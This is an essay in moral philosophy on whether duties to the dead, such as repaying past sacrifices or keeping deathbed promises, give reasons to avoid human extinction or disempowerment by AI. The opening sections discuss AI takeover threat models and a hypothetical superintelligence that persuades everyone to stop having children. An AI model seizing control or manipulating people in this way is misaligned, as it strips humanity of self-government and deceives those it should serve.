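# Obligations to past generations as a reason to avoid human disempowerment by AI

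## Disempowerment, extinction and reasons that do not rest on welfare

Human disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. People who want to prevent AI from causing it usually argue from welfare, pointing to the suffering and death that a loss of control could cause, or to the good lives that might never follow. Some philosophers have offered reasons that do not depend on welfare. One is that the living owe something to the dead, who made sacrifices for a future they expected human beings to have. Another is that much of what people value today depends on there being people later. Nearly all of this work concerns human extinction, and most of these philosophers did not take the further step of applying it to disempowerment.

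### Losing control and dying out

Extinction means the end of *Homo sapiens*, and disempowerment can happen without it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat the two as separate outcomes and describe a world in which people stay numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose influence over where civilisation goes. Under their definition, people must have lost both the influence and any realistic means of getting it back, so a government that lets a machine assess taxes but could take the job back next year has not disempowered anyone. People can also remain in control without supervising every decision, as long as they have working institutions through which they can challenge decisions and change the objectives that AI systems pursue.

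Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, calls this loss "disenfranchisement", one of three forms of disempowerment that the paper distinguishes. A world ruled by one human dictator would not count, because a human would still be making the decisions. Bales also links the loss of control to extinction. People who care about humanity's survival now make many of the decisions on which it depends, and humanity would lose that safeguard if indifferent AI systems took over. Extinction would also mean disempowerment, because an extinct species can't make decisions.

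Extinction through AI, unlike extinction through an asteroid, might leave behind AI systems that continue to build, plan and spread. Some writers define "humanity" broadly enough to include such descendants. There are therefore two outcomes to consider, one in which AI systems replace human beings and one in which human beings live on under AI systems they cannot direct.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned a Toronto audience of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" and said that even if people survived, a takeover would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He called the three-year risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member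 puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

### The argument from future lives

The usual argument that extinction would be uniquely bad appeals to the future lives it would prevent. If humanity survives, many more people will probably live, and most of their lives will probably be worth living. Other things equal, a world with more good lives is better. Extinction would therefore be worse than the deaths it involves, and how much worse depends on how many people would have lived afterwards.

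The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity and a catastrophe that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two catastrophes is much greater than the difference between peace and the first, because only extinction prevents everything that might have come later. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) reports estimates of how many future people that could include. The astronomer Carl Sagan assumed ten million more years, a constant population of five billion and lifetimes of a hundred years, and arrived at 500 trillion. The eight billion people who would die if extinction happened now are about one 60,000th of that number. Estimates that include digital people, living in simulations on computers spread across space, reach at least 10^58.

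In a paper whose abstract Queen's University has published, Owen Clifton calls the utilitarian form of this argument the dominant view of why extinction is worth postponing. Clifton objects that a sufficiently populous dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, so total happiness cannot explain why losing the utopia would be terrible but losing the dystopia would not.

The argument applies less well to disempowerment than to extinction. If people went on living well under AI rule, the number of good lives need not fall. If AI successors had good lives, the total might even be higher if they replaced humans, and the larger estimates already count mostly digital people. A defender can fairly reply that control over one's future is part of a good life, or at least protects it, but the objection to disempowerment then depends on a forecast of how well disempowered people would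 fare.

### Neutrality and the No Complainants Claim

Many people reject the premise that additional good lives make the world better. They accept neutrality, the view that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. John Broome, in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, states the view by comparing two worlds that are alike except that one contains an extra person. For a wide range of lives, between a bad life and a very good one, neither world is better. Jan Narveson's slogan is that we favour "making people happy" and are neutral about "making happy people". The underlying thought, in Parfit's wording, is that "what is bad must be bad for someone" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*). Apart from any killing, extinction is a very large reduction in the number of future people, and someone who accepts neutrality has no reason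 to think that reduction bad in itself. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, holds that, other things equal, extinction makes things neither better nor worse, and that what matters is to do the best we can for each person who does or will exist.

Broome finds it intuitive that adding a person to the world is neutral, making it neither better nor worse, but he argues that this is false. "Neither better nor worse" must mean something looser than "equally good", as when two careers are too different to rank. Suppose we could add the same person at a higher or a lower level of wellbeing. If both resulting worlds were exactly as good as the original, they would be as good as each other, although one is plainly better for the person added.

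The looser reading also has a problem. In world A, a man lives to eighty. World B is the same except that it also contains a woman whose life falls in the neutral range and whose existence affects nobody else, so B is neither better nor worse than A. World C contains the same two people as B, but the man dies at sixty and the woman, still within the neutral range, gains enough to make C better than B. Since B is not worse than A, and C is better than B, C cannot be worse than A. Yet C differs from A only by a harm to the man and a supposedly neutral addition, which together should make C worse. Broome calls such neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out a harm. He points out that it could make climate change neutral, however many people it kills, merely because climate change also alters the size of future populations.

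I find no easy way around this for anyone who holds neutrality as a claim about goodness.

Broome allows that neutrality may hold as a claim about duty. Even if a couple would make the world better by having a child, they might do nothing wrong by remaining childless.

That version leads to what Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, named the No Complainants Claim, the principle that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone who exists or will exist. People who never exist cannot have a complaint about never existing. If everyone freely chose to have no children, or chose, as in one of Parfit's cases, a thousand-year life that made children impossible, humanity would end and nobody would have a grievance. An AI system that killed everyone would wrong its victims. Under this principle, however, the absence of the generations that would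 have followed would not be a further wrong.

The No Complainants Claim also makes it harder to object to disempowerment on behalf of later generations. Large events change who meets whom and which children they conceive, so most people living a few centuries after an AI takeover would never have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the takeover has not made them worse off. This is Parfit's non-identity problem. The claim allows that an act can wrong people without being worse for them, but anyone objecting on their behalf would still have to explain how the takeover wrongs them.

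Parfit granted the claim "considerable psychological force" and some moral force, but believed that a future without people would probably be very much worse. In explaining how an act can wrong people without being worse for them, he also remarked that "some of the clearest cases involve wronging people after they are dead", which matters more here than his verdict. Read literally, a principle about people who exist or will exist leaves out the dead, but Parfit evidently meant to include them. If he was right to do so, even a painless and voluntary extinction might wrong people who have already lived.

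### Three positions on extinction by superintelligence

Torres sorts views about extinction by distinguishing the process of Going Extinct from the condition of Being Extinct. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. People disagree about whether it would also be bad for other reasons. This disagreement is clear in one of Torres's scenarios, in which a superintelligent AI with extraordinary powers of persuasion convinces everyone that procreation is wrong, and humanity dies out over 120 years without coercion.

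On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the dying, so nothing in this scenario is bad. Torres holds a qualified version of this view, and stresses that it still gives ample reason to fear a violent extinction. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad, so the peaceful fading is a tragedy. The welfare-based argument is of this second kind. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong in one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists such as David Benatar think that Being Extinct would be better than carrying on. Most of them would welcome the persuasive AI and condemn a murderous one. Torres plots badness against deaths for all three positions. The line climbs until the last person dies, then levels off on equivalence views, jumps on further-loss views and falls on pro-extinctionist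 views.

The further-loss views, as Torres classifies them, include the argument from humanity's unfinished business and Günther Anders's idea that extinction would inflict a "second death" on everyone who had ever lived, because nobody would be left to remember them. A duty to the dead likewise gives a reason against extinction even if dying out hurts no one. But it does not fit the category perfectly, because Torres is mainly comparing good and bad outcomes, and a duty is a matter of right and wrong. Someone could accept an equivalence view about what is bad and still think that people who let humanity end would be failing in a duty to their predecessors.

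Kaczmarek and Beard's *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* addresses people who accept the No Complainants Claim. It argues that we should pursue a good future "solely for the sake of the past people who made these sacrifices". On this view, the unborn have no claim to exist, but their lives would help make the sacrifices worthwhile. This reason is backward-looking because it comes from what past people did, gave, wanted or suffered, whereas some other reasons replace happiness with another future good. Clifton considers one of these, the view that extinction is bad because rational activity would cease, and finds that it faces the same objection as the appeal to happiness, since we have reason to make existing people rational but not to create rational people.

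The other family of reasons also appeals to what is at stake for people who already exist, in this case the living. Samuel Scheffler's afterlife conjecture is that much of what we value would lose its point for us if humanity were about to end. An equivalence theorist can accept part of this, since despair among the last generations is suffering like any other. But Scheffler also holds that valuing something is closely tied to wanting it to last, and this claim about what valuing is does not depend on how distressed anyone becomes.

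Torres's division doesn't cover people who survive without control, because they haven't gone extinct. We can adapt it by asking whether only the process of losing control is bad, with whatever violence or deceit it involves, or whether the resulting condition is bad too. The arguments against extinction need further premises to apply to disempowerment. A duty to the dead is a reason to avoid disempowerment only if what they gave or wanted included human self-government. Otherwise, survival alone would satisfy the duty. Scheffler's conjecture has to require that later people direct their own affairs, not just that they exist, which is a stronger claim.

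### How much such reasons can weigh

All of these are best understood as pro tanto reasons, which have real weight but can be outweighed. If you break a promise to meet a friend for lunch because a stranger has collapsed and needs help, you do the right thing, but you still owe your friend an apology because the promise still counts. Kaczmarek and Beard rely on this structure. On their view, an act can be wrong in one respect and permissible on balance, and how much the living must do for past benefactors depends partly on how great a sacrifice it would require. A duty to the dead could therefore count against handing control to AI systems and still be outweighed by a large enough benefit to the living.

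*Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) argues that we should not add humanity's "final" value, its worth for its own sake, to the value of future people's welfare, because doing so will inevitably create conflicts between values. A duty to past people is different from final value, but anyone who appeals to such a duty must also say what should happen when it conflicts with welfare.

Philosophers have developed most of these arguments through particular cases. A promise to a dying grandmother raises the question whether anyone can wrong the dead. A wasted liver transplant, an inheritance held in trust and a relay race over many lifetimes suggest different things that the living might owe the dead. A world without births illustrates Scheffler's conjecture. The arguments then need testing against cases involving AI successors, comfortable people who no longer decide anything, and a generation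 offered much longer lives in exchange for humanity's future.

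## A promise to a dying grandmother: can the dead be wronged?

A dying woman asks her grandchild to carry on the family by having a child, and the grandchild promises to. After the funeral, the grandchild decides to stay childless. Many people feel that the grandchild has broken faith with her, even if they think the decision was sensible. But she no longer exists, so it is hard to see how anyone can wrong her.

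Philosophers have used this case in the debate about extinction because continuing a family resembles continuing humanity on a smaller scale. In another version, the grandchild promises nothing, and the grandmother says before she dies that she would love the family to continue. In a third, she deprives herself for most of her life to save money for the grandchild's child.

### The promise, the wish and the nest egg

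Promises bind people, and a promise to a dying grandmother to have a child is unusual only because the person who received it has died. Without the promise, only her desire remains, which seems a much weaker reason. A living grandmother can't oblige her grandchild to have a baby just by wanting a great-grandchild, just as she couldn't oblige the grandchild to become a dentist by wanting one in the family. Her death doesn't make the wish binding. If she saved money for a great-grandchild, her sacrifice is a further consideration. She asked for no promise, but she gave up comforts for the child's sake, and if the child is never born, her savings can't do what she meant them to do.

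In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns judges extinction by a contractualist standard, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She concludes that extinction would be wrong because of the pain, early death and distress it would cause existing people. A grandmother who has died suffers none of these. In a later exchange with Kaczmarek and Beard, Finneron-Burns held that nobody can betray a trust without a prior agreement. If someone gives their neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, and the neighbours remodel their kitchen instead, she thinks they have betrayed nobody. By that test, a grandchild who broke a promise to the grandmother has betrayed her, but one who only heard her wish or inherited her savings has not.

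Kaczmarek and Beard take a different view of the savings. Their original paper, *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), argues that causing extinction would wrong forebears who "sacrificed life, limb and livelihood for the good of posterity". On their account, someone who wastes the good that another person's sacrifice made possible wrongs that person, even if the two never agreed on anything. The beneficiary is bound by the reasons that the sacrifice creates, not by the benefactor's "wishes, dreams and hopes", so a wish alone creates no such duty. If the grandchild's duty is to get as much good as possible out of what the grandmother gave up, spending the savings on a cousin's education might fulfil it as well as having a baby would.

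### The Epicurean argument

Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and when it has come we no longer exist. The same reasoning applies to anything that happens after a death. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, calls this the problem of the missing subject. He sets aside any afterlife, since a grandmother watching from heaven could be upset just as a living person could. The argument applies to the broken promise as follows.

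1. A person can suffer a harm at a given time only if she exists at that time.
2. The grandmother stopped existing when she died.
3. So the broken promise does not harm her after her death.
4. It does not harm her before her death either, because the grandchild had not yet broken it, and causes do not work backwards.
5. There is no other time at which it could harm her, so it does not harm her.
6. To wrong someone is to harm her wrongfully, so it does not wrong her.

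Step 1 is about when someone is harmed, which can be later than the cause. If a company dumps toxic waste near a house, the waste can harm a child born there two years later.

People often put the sceptical case more simply by saying that the grandmother will never know, but that is a weaker argument. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back while treating him politely to his face. Even if he never finds out, this seems a misfortune for him. If Nagel is right, people can be harmed without experiencing the harm, so the grandmother's ignorance does not show that a broken promise can't harm her. But Nagel's man is alive while his friends ridicule him, so an Epicurean can agree that he suffers a harm he never feels and still accept every step of the argument above.

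### Harm to the woman she was

One response is to deny that harm needs an existing victim, or to find a substitute for the missing one. In the 1970s the philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that a person's interests can outlive her, and that the interests themselves are harmed. By 1984 he had rejected this idea as a "bizarre ontological reification" that treated each interest as a little person. He adopted a view that George Pitcher defended in the same year, which rejects step 4 instead.

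On George Pitcher's view, the broken promise harms the grandmother as she was when alive. Hauskeller (2017) explains his reasoning in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*. Pitcher says an event harms someone when it is contrary to one of her more important desires or interests. Bishop Berkeley had a son, William, who died at fourteen. Suppose William had a genetic condition that made an early death inevitable. Then Berkeley, who loved him, had the misfortune of having a son who was going to die young, and this would be true even if Berkeley didn't know or had died first. In the same way, the grandmother had the misfortune, while she was alive, of having a grandchild who was going to break a promise to her.

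Pitcher thinks that the later event makes something true of the earlier time without any backward causation. He wrote during Reagan's term that if the world were to blow up under the next president, then Reagan was already the penultimate president. Heathwood gives the example of Mia, who announces that she is smoking her last cigarette ever. If she smokes another in five years, that will make it the case that today's was not her last, but nobody will suppose that the later cigarette changed the earlier one. Similarly, whether the grandmother had a frustrated desire depends on what the grandchild does later, and if having such a desire is bad for a person, it was bad for her when she had it.

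Hauskeller objects that on this view the future is already fixed. Writing in 2017, he argued that it could not yet be true that Obama was the penultimate president, since there might well be another after Trump. But someone who believes in an open future can say that the desire becomes frustrated only when the time comes, which still requires no backward causation. Joan Callahan, another sceptic, objected that if a mortician's later negligence harms a client who is still alive, the mortician would seem to be to blame before doing anything wrong. Raymond Belliotti's answer, which seems right, is that blame can begin with the act even if the harm came earlier.

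The timing problem is therefore less serious than it looks. It is harder to show that a frustrated desire harms anyone at all. Walter Ott, in Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead*, points out that on Pitcher's definition a teacher could not grade students fairly without harming some of them. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a seemingly fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers. It is implausible that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better.

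David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019) is a book-length defense of the desire view. Timmerman (2022), in *David Boonin*, lays out its argument. In one example, Carol and Bob have agreed to be faithful, but Carol has an affair that Bob never discovers and that never affects his experience. Boonin expects readers to agree that she harms him, and argues that the best explanation is that she frustrates one of his desires. People also have desires about what happens after their deaths, and others can frustrate those too, so Boonin concludes that it is possible to harm someone who has died. To deal with cases like Parfit's stranger, he counts only desires for things relevant to the person's own life. The grandmother's desire doesn't clearly fit that restriction, because it concerns the future of her own family but also what another adult does with their own life.

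Another problem is whether desires still count once people no longer have them. Richard Brandt's six-year-old son wanted to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he no longer wants to at fifty, skipping the ride does him no harm. The dead no longer have desires either, so perhaps their past desires don't count. Defenders reply that the boy wanted the ride only on the assumption that he would still want it at fifty, whereas people who want a promise kept after their death don't assume they will still want it then. But even if the boy had insisted on having the ride whether or not he still wanted it, skipping it at fifty seems harmless. Perhaps a lost desire stops counting only when its owner has changed his mind, which the dead have not done. Heathwood answers that we could also ignore the boy's desire if he had lost it through a blow to the head. He leaves the question open.

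It is also unclear where posthumous harm would stop. Hauskeller imagines an author whose masterpiece burns after his death, turns up in a secret copy two centuries later, makes him famous, and is then forgotten for good. If events after death count, his life goes from good to bad, then to good and to bad again, and its value is never settled. In *Posthumous Repugnancy*, Kultgen (2022) argues that enough minor harms after death could make a life not worth living, even if it was exceptionally good to the very end. On this view, human extinction in a million years would damage the life of everyone who had ever hoped humanity would last.

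Timmerman thinks Boonin's argument will persuade mainly people who already believe that getting what we want is what makes our lives go well. That seems fair, since a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for us in themselves, will not accept even that Carol harmed Bob. It would be unfortunate if we could not establish duties to the dead without first settling which theory of well-being is right.

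### Wronging without harming

They don't have to wait, because step 6 is the weakest in the Epicurean argument. Parfit denied it in his remark about wronging the dead, and so does Hauskeller, who rejects posthumous harm entirely. Harming someone, he says, is like kicking them, which requires them to be there. Wronging someone is more like remembering them, which you can do a million years later. Living people can also be wronged without being harmed. A theft that happened to do the victim some good would still wrong the victim.

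The promise fits this pattern well. In *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, a review of Boonin's book, Chan (2023) observes that it is natural to think that going back on a deathbed promise is wrong because it breaks a promise, whether or not any harm results. On this view, the grandchild wronged the grandmother by ignoring her claim on them, whether or not her life went worse as a result.

An Epicurean could reply that if a person has to exist to be harmed, perhaps she also has to exist to have a claim. The legal philosopher Carl Wellman offers a way to accept this and keep the duty. In *Real Rights* (1995), he holds that only agents can have rights, so the dead have none. But rights imply duties for other people, and a duty can outlast the right that created it. While the grandmother was alive she was an agent, and the promise gave her a right, which put the grandchild under a duty to do something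 later. Her death ended the right, but the grandchild is still alive and can still carry out the duty. This is a surviving duty, meaning one that still binds the living after the person it was owed to has died.

Suppose a son promises his mother that he will scatter her ashes at sea. If duties to a person ended with her death, his would lapse before he could perform it, and the promise would never have bound him. So if people can make such promises at all, some duties to a person must survive her death.

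Wellman's approach also helps sort the three versions of the grandmother case, since a duty can survive her death only if it existed while she was alive. If she had unexpectedly recovered and lived to see her grandchild reach middle age without children, whether she had a complaint would depend on the version, and her death doesn't change the answer in any of them. If the grandchild had promised, she would have a complaint. If she had only expressed a wish, she could be disappointed but would have no complaint. If she had spent decades saving, people would disagree about whether she had one, because they disagree about what a sacrifice entitles someone to.

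### The sceptics' best case

Callahan and Ernest Partridge both deny that anyone can harm the dead, although, as Heathwood notes, Partridge accepts that we can wrong them. They are most persuasive when they explain why we should honour wills and promises without supposing that doing so is good for the dead. Living people want to provide for their children and support causes after they die, and they can do so only if they can rely on their successors. Each generation therefore has reason to maintain a practice of keeping faith with the last.

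Suppose, for example, that Alfred Nobel's family had overturned his will and spent the money on hospitals. Nobel's life would have been no different, but other people would have learned that their own wills were not safe, and they would have lost the present satisfaction of planning for a future they would not see. If heirs had routinely done this in Nobel's time, he might not have bothered to endow the prizes. This explanation doesn't depend on victims who do not exist or harms that come before their causes. It also explains why a wish counts for less than a promise, since people rely on promises but seldom on wishes.

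Secret promises pose a difficulty for the sceptic. If nobody else was in the room when the grandchild made the promise, breaking it will not weaken any practice or worry anyone making a will, yet most people would still call it a betrayal. The sceptic can answer that people making private promises want security too, so the rule that everyone has reason to support must cover secret cases. This is a good answer, but it brings the sceptic very close to Wellman. Both now say that the grandchild ought to keep the promise even though nobody will ever know, and they disagree about whether the grandchild owes this to the grandmother or to the community of people who make such promises.

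The difference matters a great deal for extinction. A practice of honouring the dead protects people who will one day be dead themselves and want their successors to honour them. The last generation would have no successors. If everyone freely chose to have no children, nobody's plans for a later century would need protecting, and the sceptics' reason for honouring the dead would weaken just when it was needed. A duty owed to the dead themselves would not weaken in this way. None of these philosophers discusses disempowerment without extinction. People living under AI rule would presumably still make wills and want others to respect them, so the sceptics' reason would keep some of its force.

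### Bodily integrity and the strength of the duty

Even if a duty survives the death of the person it is owed to, it might be too weak to matter. The grandmother case is awkward for anyone who thinks the duty does matter, because keeping the promise requires the grandchild or a partner to go through a pregnancy. One objection is that nobody, living or dead, can have a claim on what another person does with their body. If so, the promise to have a child never bound the grandchild, and a duty to our ancestors to keep the species going could not require anyone to reproduce.

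Defenders of duties to the dead can reply that an absolute exemption for the body is ad hoc, because we accept other duties that burden the body. Suppose a man agrees to donate bone marrow, and doctors destroy the patient's own marrow to prepare for the transplant. If he then backs out, he does the patient a terrible wrong, although few people think anyone may strap him down and take the marrow. He still owes the donation, even though bodily integrity limits what others may force him to do. Anyone who says bodily integrity cancels a promise to the dead has to explain why the dead are different.

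This reply defeats the absolute exemption, but it does not show that the grandchild must have a baby. The marrow donor faces a modest burden, and a life depends on him. The grandchild faces a pregnancy, or asks a partner to, and then decades of responsibility for a child who deserves to be wanted by their parents. Kaczmarek and Beard borrow Frances Kamm's distinction between how much effort a duty can demand and which duty takes priority when two conflict. They also hold that nobody can oblige another person to accept a greater sacrifice than he or she accepted. A deathbed promise might well require an expensive trip to scatter ashes, but it is hard to believe that it could require parenthood of someone who has come to dread it. The grandchild still has a pro tanto reason to keep the promise, and should not have made it lightly, but may break it.

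Boonin suggests weighing the claims of the dead against those of the living by the strength of the desires behind them. Chan finds this too brief to settle large conflicts. In the late 1700s, for example, Paris moved the bones from its overflowing cemeteries to what became the Catacombs. The dead would probably have objected, and the living clearly benefited. Chan also points out that the dead greatly outnumber the living, and that their identities are settled, so the non-identity problem does not arise for them. If only strength of desire counted, the claims of the dead might outweigh everyone else's, and a defender of these duties has to explain why they should not.

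The bodily objection matters less for the whole species than for one family. Humanity can continue without any reluctant person having a child, as long as enough other people want children. Keeping humans in charge of important decisions doesn't require anyone to become pregnant. It could have other drawbacks, such as slower medical progress if people held back AI systems that might have sped it up, and these would also count against the duty.

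The case extends this far if some duties survive the person they were owed to, and the promise gives good reason to think they do. We don't have to settle whether breaking it made the grandmother's life worse, or whether the dead have rights. But the grandmother and her grandchild knew each other, and the grandchild made her a promise. Nobody alive today promised anything to a soldier who died in 1916, or to the farmers and doctors of earlier centuries. If we owe them a human future, that duty must come from something other than a promise.

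## A wasted liver transplant: making past sacrifices worthwhile

Kaczmarek and Beard think a sacrifice can create such a duty without any promise. In their main example, Jeff is very ill through no fault of his own and needs a liver transplant. Michael, a stranger with no obligation to help, gives Jeff part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later.

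Most people will think that Jeff acted badly, and many will think that Michael in particular has a complaint against him, although there is no promise in the story.

### Ten years for forty

Suppose the new liver could have given Jeff another forty years. If he had looked after himself, Michael would have lost ten years and Jeff would have gained forty, a net gain of thirty. Michael would have lost three months for each year Jeff gained. Instead Jeff gained four months, so the two men together lost nine years and eight months, and Michael lost two and a half years for each month Jeff gained.

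Michael's life is ten years shorter whether or not Jeff drinks, and the drinking won't upset Michael if he never hears about it. But it does change what Michael's sacrifice achieves, which Kaczmarek and Beard call the sacrifice's moral worthwhileness. They sometimes say that wasting a sacrifice makes the harm of it worse. Their case against Jeff doesn't need that claim if we can wrong people without harming them, as the broken deathbed promise suggests.

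Now suppose that Jeff stays sober and cures cancer, and the cure gives a million people five more years each. The ten years Michael gave up have helped to give others five million, and Jeff's own forty hardly matter by comparison. Michael foresaw none of this, yet it seems to make his sacrifice far more worthwhile. If so, the benefits that make his sacrifice worthwhile can go to people he never meant to help, and they can be much larger than he expected. The argument about humanity relies on both points.

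### The Unfinished Business Account

Kaczmarek and Beard turn the example into a general principle, the Unfinished Business Account. Suppose a person reasonably judges that a supererogatory act, one that goes beyond her duty, will enable someone else to achieve a greater good, and she performs it at great sacrifice to herself. If the beneficiary then fails to promote the good that her act made possible, he wrongs her. (Other philosophers use "unfinished business" for projects that the dead began and left incomplete, which is a different idea.)

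The judgement must be reasonable but need not be correct. If Michael knew that Jeff had already ruined two transplants and was bringing whisky to the hospital, he could not reasonably expect his gift to give Jeff forty years, and he would have no complaint of this kind. If he had good grounds for expecting forty years, it doesn't matter that Jeff had an undetected heart defect and could have lived only twenty.

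The act must also go beyond duty. If Michael had destroyed Jeff's liver by poisoning him, he would have owed Jeff whatever help he could give. This condition is harder to apply to history, because many people were forced to make their sacrifices. The men Britain conscripted from 1916 did not choose to do more than their duty. Enslaved people produced much of the wealth that later generations inherited, and they suffered more than most volunteers, but they had no choice either. Read literally, the account implies that volunteers have a complaint but conscripts and slaves don't, which seems the wrong way round. A defender could say that conscripts and slaves have other claims on us, such as to redress, but that would take a separate argument, and it isn't obvious that redress would require humanity to continue.

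Someone who did Jeff only a small favour, such as driving him to the hospital, might be annoyed to hear about the drinking, but has no complaint comparable to Michael's.

Finally, the good that the benefactor expects must be greater than what she gives up. Kaczmarek and Beard now doubt this condition. Suppose Michael gives up ten years knowing that Jeff can gain at most eight. The account then gives Michael no complaint if Jeff drinks himself to death in four months. But people may give away more than others will gain, and doing so can be honourable. Jeff seems to wrong this Michael too. Kaczmarek and Beard suggest replacing "a greater good" with "some good", though they warn that this may bring other complications. The change looks like an improvement, because history must contain many people who gave up more than they could have achieved, such as a parent who ruined her health to keep a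 child in school for one more year.

### From one patient to humanity

Kaczmarek and Beard developed the account to deal with a case in which everyone alive freely decides that humanity should end. Their argument, which we can call the worthwhileness argument, runs roughly like this:

1. If someone reasonably judges that a supererogatory act, at great sacrifice to herself, will enable others to achieve a greater good, those others wrong her if they fail to promote the good that her act made possible.
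2. Many past people made sacrifices of this kind for those who would come after them.
3. People alive today are among the beneficiaries.
4. Much of the good that these sacrifices made possible consists of good lives that nobody has lived yet, and nobody will live them if humanity ends.
5. So if people alive today caused human extinction, they would fail to promote that good.
6. The living can wrong people who have died.
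7. So if people alive today caused human extinction, they would wrong many past people, even if everyone alive had agreed to it.

The deathbed promise supports the claim that the living can wrong the dead. If Michael died the day before Jeff took his first drink, Jeff would still have a duty to him. The conclusion is compatible with the No Complainants Claim, since past people would have a complaint about a unanimous and painless extinction.

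Another weakness of the analogy is that Jeff bears nearly all of the loss himself when he drinks. If the present generation let humanity end, most of the lost good would have gone to other people, who would then never exist. The version in which Jeff could cure cancer is closer, because his drinking could deprive others of a benefit, but the cancer patients exist whatever he does.

### Luck, foresight and consent

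Suppose Jeff never touches alcohol and a bus kills him after four months. The arithmetic is the same as before, but he hasn't wronged Michael. On this account, the wrong lies in failing to promote the good, and Jeff was promoting it when the bus hit him. Similarly, if an asteroid that nobody could deflect destroyed humanity, past sacrifices would be less worthwhile, but nobody would have wronged the people who made them.

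Suppose instead that a generation risks nuclear war over a trivial dispute and, by luck, no war breaks out. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) mentions the view that acting negligently towards someone can wrong them even if, by luck, it does them no harm. If that is right, the reckless generation failed its predecessors even though everybody survived.

Bad luck on the benefactor's side is harder for this account to handle. A volunteer who died in an attack that achieved nothing may have judged reasonably, but his act made no good possible, so his successors have nothing to promote. The account therefore implies that people whose sacrifices achieved nothing have no complaint, however much they gave.

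Another objection is that hardly anyone in the past was thinking about the far future. The original paper is open to this objection because it describes the people we would wrong as having made grave sacrifices for later generations and "the long-term future of our species". A medieval farmer who wore herself out clearing a field was probably thinking of her children and grandchildren.

Kaczmarek and Beard can answer that the duty isn't limited to what the benefactor hoped for. The farmer reasonably expected her work to benefit her family more than it burdened her, which is enough to satisfy their account. The beneficiaries must then respond to all the good her work made possible, including good she never imagined, just as the cancer cure counts although Michael never imagined it.

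This answer still covers the farmer, but it makes her complaint harder to understand. She cleared the field to feed her grandchildren, and it fed them. It is odd to say that people eight centuries later wrong her if they let humanity end. Michael's complaint is easy to understand partly because he gave up ten years so that Jeff would survive. He would have a much weaker complaint, if any, against a Jeff who lived soberly to old age but made no effort to cure cancer. A benefactor seems to have less of a complaint about losing a good when that good is further from what she was trying to achieve.

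The remaining objection is about consent. Unlike Jeff, who could have refused the liver, nobody alive today had a chance to refuse the benefits of earlier sacrifices. It seems unfair that people could put strangers in their debt by doing them favours they never asked for.

Kaczmarek and Beard respond by limiting the duty. They cap it at the size of the benefactor's own sacrifice, and they say that a duty that plays a decisive part in our choices should be "broadly in line with our long-term interests" and fit our conception of a good life. So Michael could expect Jeff to put up with dull evenings and regular blood tests, but not to spend forty years in misery to stay alive.

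These limits deal with the worry about Jeff fairly well, but it's less clear how they apply to humanity. If each of a million ancestors gave up ten years, perhaps none of them alone can ask a living person for more than ten, but that leaves open whether they can ask for more together. The limit concerning our own interests causes a bigger problem. The argument is meant for a case in which everyone wants humanity to end, and for those people, having children and preparing the world for them might not fit their conception of a good life. Parfit's people who choose thousand-year lives without children are in much the same position. By Kaczmarek and Beard's own standard, the duty would then give only a pro tanto reason against extinction, not a decisive one. Yet the abstract of *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* calls the extinction of humanity by unanimous choice a "heinous act",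 which is too strong for an act that is wrong in one respect and perhaps permissible overall.

### The million dollars

In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns replied to Kaczmarek and Beard's argument. They had written that people who make sacrifices entrust the beneficiaries with a duty to get as much value as possible from those sacrifices. She answered this claim with her objection about trust and prior agreement, and her example of the neighbours who choose a new kitchen over a college fund.

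Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours betray the giver's trust but may be justified in doing so. The giver trusted them to do what they ought to do, which was to make the most of the sacrifice. But to set up the college fund they would have to give up the kitchen, a sacrifice of their own. Morality leaves people some freedom to favour their own projects, and if the neighbours badly want a change in how they live, they may use that freedom here.

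Finneron-Burns has the stronger argument about the word "trust". If the giver trusted the neighbours only to do what they ought to do, then they must already have had a duty to make the most of the gift, and the trust can't explain why they had it. Kaczmarek and Beard partly concede this by allowing that "trust" may be the wrong term. They rely instead on the liver transplant, which they think shows it is common sense that some sacrifices give other people reasons to act.

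Finneron-Burns could object that Jeff did agree to something. A patient who accepts part of a stranger's liver normally understands that he is supposed to look after it, and perhaps Jeff wronged Michael by going back on that understanding. But suppose Jeff was in a coma when the surgeons operated. He wakes with a new liver, reads a letter explaining what Michael sacrificed, and starts drinking anyway. Michael's complaint may be a little weaker in this case, but he still has one, even though Jeff agreed to nothing. People alive today are in a similar position, since they were already benefiting from other people's sacrifices before they could accept or refuse anything.

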